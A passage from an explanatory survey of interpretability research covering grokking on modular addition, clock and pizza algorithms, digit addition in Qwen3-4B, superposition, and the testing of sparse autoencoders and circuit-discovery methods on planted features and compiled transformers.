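The first two steps multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which requires a nonlinear part of the network. The last step is linear, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each answer and can serve as output weights.

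### Evidence from a trained transformer

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argued that small transformers learn this algorithm. Its main example was a one-layer transformer trained with strong weight decay on 30% of the addition table for p = 113. The model fitted the training data quickly but took about 10,000 epochs to reach nearly 100% test accuracy.

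The first sign was periodicity in the network's embedding, which turns each input symbol into a vector. The embedding's Fourier transform, which rewrites it as a sum of waves, had sizeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies for p = 113. Later parts of the network used five frequencies, the same ones as in the calculation above.

Several different calculations could use periodic weights, so Nanda and colleagues looked for evidence of the trigonometric identities. The matrix that turns the 512 hidden units into scores was within 0.55% of one built from ten waves over c, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. A different combination of hidden units sets the strength of each wave. The required function, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), explained 93–98% of each combination's variance across inputs a and b.

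They then removed parts of the calculation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, whereas deleting any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70%, so whatever else the network computed was making its predictions slightly worse. When they removed the ten combinations of hidden units, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 obtained by guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

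### Progress that test accuracy does not show

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they defined two progress measures to look for it earlier in the same training run. Restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the scores, so it falls as the trigonometric solution improves. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and is measured on the training data, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

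Until epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together, which means the network was memorising without using the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall because the trigonometric solution was forming. Test loss then dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, along with the total size of the weights. Nanda and colleagues attribute this last phase to weight decay removing the memorised solution, which needs larger weights.

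These measures are of limited use for forecasting. Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network and had no way to predict when the jump would happen.

Other researchers have since found hidden progress with measures that do not need the key frequencies. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) separated the last layer of each network from the layers below. In modular addition, permutations and parity, the lower layers improved gradually from early in training, while the last layer overfitted the training examples. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) measured the resulting delay. They trained 20 networks with p = 31 and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a range they chose before starting the runs. Over that range, training accuracy stayed at 100% and training loss varied by less than 8%, but test accuracy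 climbed from zero to above 90%. A new last layer, fitted to the same training pairs, reached 90% test accuracy over 3,000 updates earlier than the network's own last layer. Their optimiser takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, which helps the weights keep moving when the loss is flat.

### Clocks and pizzas

Finding one correct algorithm that matches a network does not rule out others. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method above the clock algorithm and described a second one that starts from the same circle. Their pizza algorithm averages the positions of a and b instead of adding their angles. The average is the point

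cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

Its direction is half the required angle, or exactly opposite if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle gives w(a + b) in both cases. A network of ReLUs can do this approximately, because it can compute absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when a and b lie almost opposite each other on the circle. For p = 7, frequency 1 and a − b = 3, the factor is 0.22, and the right answer's lead shrinks from 0.38 to 0.08. At frequency 2, the same two numbers lie closer together and the factor is 0.90. Using both frequencies raises the lead to 0.76.

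Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained with p = 59. In one, attention was constant, so it simply added the two embeddings. The other had ordinary attention, which can multiply quantities from the two inputs. Both gave perfect answers, but two tests separated them:

- The pizza score depends on a − b even when c is correct, and the clock score does not. Zhong and colleagues divided the variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b by its variation over all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.
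- In the pizza algorithm, a small change to either embedding has the same effect on the score. The similarity between the two effects was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks switched from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Changing only the width could therefore change which algorithm the tests detected, without affecting accuracy. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

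In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues challenged the distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the two published models, grouped the hidden units by frequency, and examined the units' inputs. In both models, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed the filled disc that averaging produces, whereas a clock would have put them on the circle's edge. The researchers conclude that both types of attention lead to the same algorithm, and that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

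Zhong and colleagues examined the network's scores and how they respond to the embeddings, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the inputs to the hidden layer. Two networks can begin with the same disc and still process it differently afterwards, so whether they use the same algorithm depends partly on how similar two calculations must be to count as one. The dispute also narrows what Nanda and colleagues' experiments established. Removing frequencies from the scores shows that the network needs them, but not how it combines a and b, because any method that ends in the same waves would respond in much the same way.

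### The same problem with permutations

A similar disagreement arose over a larger family of tasks, in which networks learn to combine two elements of a group. A group is a set whose elements combine according to fixed rules, such as the numbers modulo p under addition or the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks represent each element x by a matrix ρ(x), multiply the matrices for the inputs a and b, and score each answer c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. For modular addition, ρ(x) can be a rotation by the angle wx. The trace is then 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the proposal includes the trigonometric algorithm as a special case.

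Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on permutations with the same architecture and came to a different conclusion. In their account, a typical hidden unit tests the product for a simple property, such as whether object 1 ends up in position 5. The unit receives one number that depends on the first permutation and another that depends on the second, and these cancel exactly when the product has the property. Twenty-five such properties are enough to identify any arrangement of five objects. The set of permutations that share one of these properties is called a coset. Power and colleagues had already noticed that a trained network's output weights for permutations formed clusters that matched cosets.

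Stander and colleagues tested their account by changing the networks. If cancellation matters, reversing the sign of one of the two numbers should ruin the result, and reversing both should have no effect. Over 128 networks, accuracy fell to 0% in the first case and stayed at 100% in the second. They also replaced the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative totals, with an absolute value, which is positive whenever the numbers fail to cancel. The loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict, even though the networks had not been trained with that function.

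Most of the evidence that the network multiplies matrices is also consistent with it using cosets. For example, the scores correlate with the trace, but so does the number of cosets that c shares with the correct product. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the simple case where ρ(x) is 1 or −1.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both earlier accounts left much of the networks' structure unexplained, and combines them into a third. It tests the new account by using it to prove guarantees about how well a network performs. The proofs succeeded for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks where they failed did not fit the account. This is a stricter test than looking for correlations, because an account that leaves out important structure will not yield a useful guarantee.

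### Weights without training

Researchers who completely understand a solution should be able to write down weights that implement it. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) did this for a network simple enough to solve analytically. Gromov chose the phases of the waves so that they reinforce each other at the right answer.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe each hidden unit by a frequency and a phase φ, and their description makes it possible to build a very small example. Each unit adds cos(wa + φ) and cos(wb + φ), squares the total, and contributes to answer c with the weight cos(wc + 2φ). Squaring supplies the product of a term in a and a term in b. With three units per frequency, at φ = 0, π/3 and 2π/3, every term that still depends on φ cancels, and the average contribution is

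½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c)).

The first term is the trigonometric score. The other two raise the scores of the answers 2a and 2b, but by half as much. For p = 7, summing over all three frequencies gives the right answer a score of 1.25 when a and b differ, compared with 0.375 for 2a and 2b and −0.5 for the rest. Nine hidden units therefore complete the whole table without training.

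Trained networks can come close to this design. He, Wang and colleagues trained a network of 512 ReLUs on the complete addition table for p = 23. Each unit settled on a single frequency, its output phase was twice its input phase, and the phases were spread almost evenly. Together the units used all 11 possible frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five of 56.

Explaining why training finds such weights is a separate problem. He, Wang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that within each unit the frequency that starts out larger and with better-aligned phases grows exponentially faster than the others, so the random starting weights determine which frequency the unit ends up with. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects to theories that begin by writing the weights as waves, because they presuppose that waves are the relevant description, and training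 need not find waves just because waves can solve the task. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data, and extends its method to other tasks.

### How language models add

Unlike in modular addition, answers in ordinary addition do not wrap round, so a model has to keep track of a number's size. Ordinary addition also involves carrying when numbers have several digits, which a network avoids if it treats each number as a single symbol.

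*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work suggests language models encode numbers on spirals or with trigonometric functions. One example is *Language models use trigonometry to do addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025). A helix, which is a circle stretched along an axis, can encode both a number's last digit and its size. If it makes one turn every ten numbers, 3 and 13 have the same angle but different heights. The angle gives the last digit, as in modular addition, and the height gives the size. This would let a model reuse the circular method, but the clock and the pizza show that the same encoding can be used in more than one calculation.

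Wen and colleagues studied how a language model fails at addition. They had Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, add three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems, and examined its last layer as it produced each digit. The internal states formed ten clusters, one for each output digit, and within each cluster they were arranged by the amount carried from the right. In most errors, the digit was off by one and the internal state lay in the gap between neighbouring clusters.

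They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the quantity carried into the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to 1. If the model's estimate has a small random error, the carry will be wrong mainly when the true quantity is close to a whole number. The error rate followed this pattern, and the best fit gave the random error a standard deviation of about 0.05. With this much noise, the carry is almost never wrong when the true quantity is 1.51, but when it is 1.01, the estimate falls below 1 about 42% of the time.

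Two interventions support this account. Wen and colleagues pushed internal states along the line between two clusters, and states near the boundary needed a smaller push to change the output digit than states deep inside a cluster. They also trained simple decoders to read the column sum and the carry from the last layer, and recalculated the digit whenever the model's output was inconsistent with both. This raised accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a separate comparison, a version that always used the decoded values scored 86.7%. Supplying the true carry raised this to 96.0%, but supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry is the main weakness.

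The results partly support using the toy problem as a guide. Each output digit is a column sum plus a carry, modulo 10, which is the same kind of task. But the digits 0 and 9 lie far apart in Qwen3-4B's last layer, whereas on a clock face they would be neighbours, and the errors come from carrying, which modular addition leaves out. Wen and colleagues decoded and steered the model's states but did not trace the full calculation through its layers, so a circular step could still occur in an earlier layer. Qwen3-4B also processes numbers one digit at a time, and models that group digits may work differently.

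### Grokking beyond small tables

The late jump could be common in other kinds of training even if the algorithm does not transfer. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. They trace it to the size of the weights. Training loss stays low once the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only at intermediate sizes. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data early and generalise only after weight decay has shrunk the weights. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan cite a theoretical result in which this delay is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, so halving λ roughly doubles the delay.

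Grokking can be produced on images, but it may not happen there under normal conditions. Chou and colleagues re-examined the MNIST digits example from *Omnigrok* and found that the unusual training set-up had first damaged the network's internal representation, and that the apparent late generalisation came from this damage and a poorly matched last layer. In modular addition, by contrast, the representation had been improving all along.

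Grokking would be hard to recognise in language-model pretraining. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on each pair about 10,000 times before it generalised. A language model is usually trained on most of its text only once or a few times and never predicts it perfectly, so there may be no point at which it has fitted the training data but not yet generalised. A late jump in one skill is not enough to identify grokking, because the deep linear networks of the previous section also learn their weaker modes after a plateau, without memorising. Some researchers nevertheless use the term for language models, as Lv and colleagues did in a 2025 paper on how these models learn to copy. One reason to doubt that it applies is that both Power and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues found that the gap between training and test performance closes when the training set is large enough.

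In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the long training that grokking requires produces a better model. They invented 40,000 facts and trained a transformer to combine two at a time, such as who someone's spouse is and when that spouse was born. The transformer reuses the same weights in several layers. Its training data included every fact on its own, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a combined question. The model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to identify the intermediate person in its middle layers. Its answers to combined questions about the held-out 5% stabilised only after a million steps.

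When the researchers added combined questions that used each reserved fact in both positions, the model reached the same reasoning path within 300,000 steps. It was also no worse at learning new facts later. This suggests that the extra training compensates for missing examples rather than producing a different kind of reasoning.

In this experiment, the late jump in accuracy also occurred without the mechanism people associate with it. When the added questions used the reserved facts only in the second position, the accuracy curve still looked like grokking, but the model did not reach its answers by first identifying the intermediate person. Even models that did identify this person had trouble after learning 2,000 new facts. They could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a combined question, but not as the second. These findings apply to transformers that share weights between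 layers. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* notes that standard transformers have difficulty combining separately learned facts this way even after long training.

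## Planted features and circuits as tests of interpretability tools

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Nanda and colleagues could recognise the features of their modular-addition network because the mathematics limited the candidates to 56 frequencies. Researchers have no such list for a language model, whose features may range from closing brackets to Canada, so they search for them with automatic tools. They can test a tool by running it on artificial data in which they have planted the features, or on a network whose circuit they chose in advance.

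### Two features in one dimension

A layer of a network represents its input as a list of numbers called activations. If the list has 768 numbers, at most 768 features can have directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues proposed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), partly to explain why a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

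*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network has only one dimension for both. It gives them the weights 1 and −1, stores h = f₁ − f₂, and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

If only f₁ is active, h is 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0. If only f₂ is active, h is −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1. These outputs are correct, as are the outputs when neither feature is active. The outputs are wrong only when both features are active, because the features cancel in h and both outputs are 0 instead of 1. The squared error is then 2. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p².

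A network that stores f₁ alone and always outputs 0 for f₂ has an expected error of p. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error when 2p² < p, or p < 1/2. The relative advantage grows as the features become rarer. At p = 0.1 the errors are 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without, and at p = 0.01 they are 0.0002 and 0.01.

Biases do not change this conclusion. They let the one-feature network output p for the feature it dropped, which lowers its error to p(1 − p). With suitable weights and biases, the sharing network's error also falls, to

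2p²(1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²],

which is still the smaller of the two for every p below 1/2.

The ReLU is essential because a linear readout of h can explain at most half the variance of either feature. Both features contribute equally to h, so this limit holds however rare they are. The ReLU readout explains a share of 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99% at p = 0.01. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from activations, can therefore score badly on a feature that the network stores almost perfectly.

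The networks trained by Elhage and colleagues also placed three features in a plane, at 120° to one another. When one feature is active, the readouts for the other two are negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel, and the readouts are the same as for an input with no active features.

### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations, a, as a combination of a few active features:

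f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc),  â = W_dec f + b_dec.

The entries of f are called latents, and they usually far outnumber the dimensions of a. The encoder, W_enc, computes a value for every latent, and σ, a ReLU or a variant, sets most of these values to zero. Each column of the decoder, W_dec, is the direction that one latent contributes when active. The two b terms are biases. Training brings the reconstruction â close to a and limits L0, the average number of active latents per input. For the two features above, a perfect SAE would have two latents, with decoder directions 1 and −1.

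The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents, but latents that achieve this need not match the features that the original network uses. Researchers don't know a language model's true features, so they can't check the match directly and rely on indirect scores. Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can detect a known concept, such as the language of a text. Automated interpretability measures how well a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict when it is active. SAEBench, the standard test suite, collects eight such measures.

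SAEs can score highly without learning the right directions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models but froze the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept the decoder close to its random start. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability and 0.69 on sparse probing with a single latent, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72.

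### Sixteen thousand planted features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, supply the missing list by replacing the language model with a generator of artificial activations. It works as follows:

1. Give each of 16,384 features a random direction in 768 dimensions, then adjust the directions to reduce their overlap. On average, a feature still has a cosine of about 0.15 with the one that overlaps it most.
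2. For each sample, choose at random which features are active. The probabilities run from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest, with weak correlations between features.
3. Enforce a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 form 128 family trees, in the way that "golden retriever" comes under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and never together with a sibling.
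4. Multiply the direction of each active feature by a random strength, add the results together, and add a constant vector.

About 34 features are active in a typical sample. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

Two scores compare the SAE with the planted features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the cosine between their directions. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. It combines precision, the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects. Both scores are 1 for a perfect SAE.

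None of the five types that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested came close to that. The highest average F1 was about 0.88. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later reported MCC values between 0.56 and 0.79 for 35 SAEs on the same data.

Linear probes, which learn from labelled examples, reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations do contain the information. The comparison favours the probes, however, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned each probe's threshold to maximise F1 but counted a latent as active whenever its value was above zero.

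The types differ mainly in how they select the active latents:

| SAE type | Selection of active latents | Reconstruction | Recovery of planted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest across a batch of inputs | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| JumpReLU | Keeps those above a learned threshold | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Matryoshka | As BatchTopK, but the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must each reconstruct the input on their own | Poor | Best |
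| Matching pursuit | Picks one at a time to fit whatever is left over | Best | Poor |

Matching pursuit selects latents one at a time, without an encoder. It finds the latent whose direction best fits the activations, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. To see why matching pursuit reconstructs activations so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. The planted features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, the other SAEs reconstructed less of the activations, but matching pursuit reconstructed more, even as its MCC and F1 fell.

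A rough calculation shows how that can happen. The best fit to a random vector among 4,096 random directions accounts for about 1.7% of the vector's squared length in 768 dimensions and about 5% in 256. A method that repeatedly picks the best fit can therefore reconstruct more when the same number of directions is packed into fewer dimensions, even if it has found no real features. A researcher studying a language model would see only the good reconstruction.

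### Choosing the number of active latents

Good reconstruction can also mislead a researcher about L0, which many papers treat as a free choice. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 50 features at right angles to each other in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, yet the SAE's squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE built from the true features and limited to the same L0.

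A small example shows how mixing features can lower an SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose that feature A is rare, and that feature B appears only with A, half the time. Both have strength 1, their directions are at right angles, and the SAE may use only one latent per input. A latent that points exactly along A reconstructs A perfectly when it is alone but misses B when both are present, so its average squared error on these inputs is 0.5. Tilting the latent about 32° towards B lowers the average error to 0.19. Training therefore tilts the latent, even though it then no longer represents either feature.

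Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct set of directions is not a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent moves away from it even if training starts there. The mixing follows the correlations between features, so a latent also picks up a negative amount of any feature that tends to be absent when its own is present. Raising L0 to the right value later in training did not fully repair the damage, but starting with L0 too high and then lowering it did no lasting harm.

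They looked for the same problem in language models, where the true features are unknown, by measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. This average should rise when many latents contain pieces of the same features, and on the planted data it was lowest at the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The average cosine rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and performance on more than 100 sparse-probing tasks peaked at about the same L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

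This is better evidence for the warning against a low L0 than for any particular value. For one layer of Gemma, the curve was almost flat over a wide range above 200. In another layer, at an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become purer and others more mixed, so one setting may be too high for some latents and too low for others. Even planted data may not have a single best L0. On SynthSAEBench, where the SAE has too few latents for all the features, Chanin found that MCC stayed high at large L0 while F1 declined.

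### Using planted features to test the scores

Chanin also used the planted features to check the scores that researchers apply to language models. For three of the SAEBench measures, this meant building equivalent tasks from planted features:

- Sparse probing, with "is feature 1,347 active?" in place of a question about language or profession.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR), which starts with a probe trained on examples in which two concepts always occur together. It measures how much of the resulting bias disappears when the researcher switches off the latents linked to the unwanted concept.
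- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which switches off the latents that matter most for one class and measures whether the probe for that class suffers more than the probes for related classes.

The test included an artificial SAE with 4,096 of the true directions and the exact strength of each, making it the best possible SAE of that size. It scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents switched off instead of the usual 10, SCR's rank correlation with MCC was −0.64, so SAEs with higher MCC tended to score lower. TPP's correlation with MCC was −0.03 at its usual setting.

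Sparse probing did better, with a correlation with MCC of about 0.5 to 0.9 for features within the SAE's range. But at the usual setting of 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, so scores barely differed between good and mediocre SAEs.

The SCR result shows that its score does not always rise with quality. This result is for the synthetic version of the task, where SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 as Chanin changed the generator's settings. Evidence from a real model, Gemma-2-2B, supports it. With 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores for the model's SAEs both fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. SCR also fell at its usual setting for two of the four SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either SCR or TPP.

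Planted features cannot test automated interpretability, because they have no meaning that can be put into words. The same is true of RAVEL, which measures whether changing some latents alters one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others. These scores gave similar results when repeated, but their accuracy is unknown.

### From planted data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. SAEs rely on the assumption that features are directions that add up. The planted data satisfy this assumption exactly, whereas a language model may do so only roughly. A method that fails on the planted data should therefore be unlikely to work on a language model, but success on the planted data does not show that it will.

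The argument holds only if the planted data are no harder than real activations in any way that affects the method. Some of the settings are based on real models. The activation vectors have the same length as those in a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The overlap between features is about what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The billion is a guess, but the overlap depends only weakly on it. For random directions, the overlap grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features, so a thousand times as many features would raise it by only about 15%.

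The strength of the correlations, the shape of the hierarchy and the frequencies have less support. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right values for a language model, and that real networks may contain things nobody has thought to plant. When they varied these settings, Matryoshka SAEs still led on feature recovery and matching pursuit still led on reconstruction.

A different generator produced a very different ranking. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with no correlations or hierarchy, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of the directions, while Matryoshka recovered 0.03%. BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only three directions.

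Matryoshka SAEs led on five of SAEBench's eight measures in a comparison of SAEs with about 65,000 latents, although by the lower-bound argument they should do badly on language models, whose features are also directions that add up. The results probably differ from those on planted data because a Matryoshka SAE has to put common, general features first, which helps when the data have a hierarchy and can only get in the way when all features are alike. Their lead on SAEBench doesn't prove that they find a language model's true features, particularly since the suite includes SCR and TPP. But a failure on planted data suggests a problem on language models only if there is reason to expect the same difficulty there.

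SynthSAEBench also reproduces five patterns seen in language models, such as Matryoshka's lead and the gap between SAEs and probes. This is encouraging, but the patterns were already known when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed the benchmark. Taking a new method that does well on the planted data and trying it on a language model is a better test of transfer.

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on a method called BeFOND. In place of an encoder, BeFOND uses repeated steps in which a latent that accounts for part of the activations makes overlapping latents less active. It also corrects for the slow learning of rare features, which otherwise receive fewer updates. On a version of SynthSAEBench with as many latents as features, BeFOND had the best MCC and F1 of the methods compared and was best at detecting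 the rarest quarter of the features.

BeFOND then did well on Gemma-2-2B. With 524,288 latents, it reached 78.9% accuracy on sparse probing with one latent. Matryoshka, the next best of the SAEs trained on the same amount of text, reached 77.4%. On RAVEL, BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK scored 0.748. Chanin had estimated that differences above about 0.004 on either measure exceed the noise from repeating the evaluation.

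The probing result is more informative than the RAVEL result, because the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues had done as well on RAVEL as fully trained ones. Still, both results favour the method that led on the planted data. Chanin co-wrote both the benchmark and the BeFOND paper, and independent researchers have not yet added similar cases.

A benchmark with a known answer also makes it easy to tune a method to the benchmark's quirks. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, the developers of SynthSAEBench describe having Claude, Anthropic's AI model, look for improvements on the benchmark by itself. Claude found a dictionary-learning paper from 2010, turned its algorithm into an encoder, and combined this with the Matryoshka design, which raised performance by a few percentage points. The developers had not yet checked whether the gains carried over to language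 models. A commenter on the post suggested that many of the high scores came from over-optimising for this one synthetic model, and proposed using a set of models with different properties.

Board games provide a test case between planted and natural features. A transformer that learns to predict chess moves has to keep track of the board, so researchers know some of what it should represent, although they did not plant it. Shi and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the board from the latents of the best SAEs with a score of 0.85. The score was 0.01 for SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights and 0.98 for linear probes. As on SynthSAEBench, the SAEs found much of the information but less than the probes did.

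The scores could be misleading even though the right answers were known. In the chess model's first layer, where probes found little information about the board, the SAEs still scored 0.52. Many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of a game, so a latent can predict them correctly without representing the current position. Leaving those squares out reduced the score to 0.01.

### Planting curves instead of directions

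All the planted features so far are single directions, and this choice affects how we judge an SAE. Days of the week, for example, seem to form a circle in the activations of language models, with Sunday next to Monday. The circle spans two dimensions, and no single direction in that plane is the whole feature.

Suppose an SAE has seven latents that point to evenly spaced places on a circle, and for each point on the circle it activates only the nearest latent. On average, it then reconstructs about 94% of the point's squared length. Most of the seven latents would count as mistakes if scored against two planted directions, although together they preserve the circle quite well.

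In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) planted whole manifolds, which are smooth curves or surfaces, or their equivalents in more dimensions. Their generator used 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each sample was the sum of one point from each of a few manifolds. They then trained SAEs with 512 latents and varied how many latents were active.

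Recovery was best with about four active latents per input. At that setting, a small, fixed group of latents covered each shape, a result Bhalla and colleagues call capture. With fewer, the SAE split each shape across unrelated groups of latents. With more, many redundant latents responded to each point, which they call dilution.

They found dilution in a language model too. They trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that reconstructing shapes such as the one for calendar years took far more latents than the dimension of the shape required. Most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit of a year and others for the decade.

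Bhalla and colleagues use this to reinterpret several complaints about SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts can learn different latents. If the feature is a circle, they may have divided it at different points. Steering a language model by changing one latent often works poorly, and one reason may be that the change pushes the activations off the curve.

Curvature cannot be the whole explanation, because SAEs also fail on SynthSAEBench, which contains no curved features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs are at fault, not the assumption that features are directions. That follows for data in which the assumption is true, but whether it also applies to a language model depends on how many of the model's features are curved, which cannot be determined from either generator.

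The direct evidence for curves in Llama is that moving activations gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next changed the model's predictions smoothly. This shows that such curves exist and affect behaviour, but not how common they are, because Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts that vary continuously.

They also tried to regroup the scattered latents according to which ones tend to be active together and which tend to exclude one another. On the planted data, the groups matched the shapes. In Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colour, political bias and the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements, which they had not specified in advance. Bhalla and colleagues consider this a workaround rather than a solution, because latents that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

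### Circuits known by construction

Even a correct list of features would not show which parts of a network use them, or how. Researchers inferred these circuits from networks trained on modular addition, but did not always agree on them. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023, instead turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the circuit is known in advance.

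One example is a program that reports what fraction of the letters so far are x. The transformer compiled from it first marks each letter with 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise. An attention head then gives equal weight to every position so far and averages the marks. After the letters x, a, x, x, the output is 3/4. The program shows which connections the network needs, and the rest are irrelevant.

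Researchers can use such a network to score circuit-discovery methods, which try to find the connections that a task depends on. If the true circuit has five connections and a method returns six, four of them correct, the method's precision is 4/6 and its recall is 4/5.

The objection to compiled networks is that their weights look unlike learned ones. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own dimensions, and a large share of the weights are exactly zero. A method could find the circuit just by following the nonzero weights, but that would not work in a trained network, where almost every weight is nonzero. Tracr can therefore be used to show that a method fails even when variables are kept separate, but not to test it on superposition, where they share dimensions.

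InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, partly addresses this objection. Its transformers are "semi-synthetic", meaning that the researchers choose the circuit but gradient descent finds the weights. During training, they replace the activity of one part of the network with its activity on a different input. The loss rises if the network's output differs from what the chosen circuit would produce. A further penalty reduces the effect on the output of parts outside the circuit. The resulting weights look more natural than compiled ones, and the correct circuit is still known. But ordinary training includes no such penalties, so circuits in ordinary networks may be less cleanly separated from the rest.

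Toy networks with known mechanisms have also been the first test for methods that split a network's weights into simple components. Shi and colleagues report that one such method recovered the correct mechanisms in several toy networks, including some with superposition and some with a mechanism spread over several layers.

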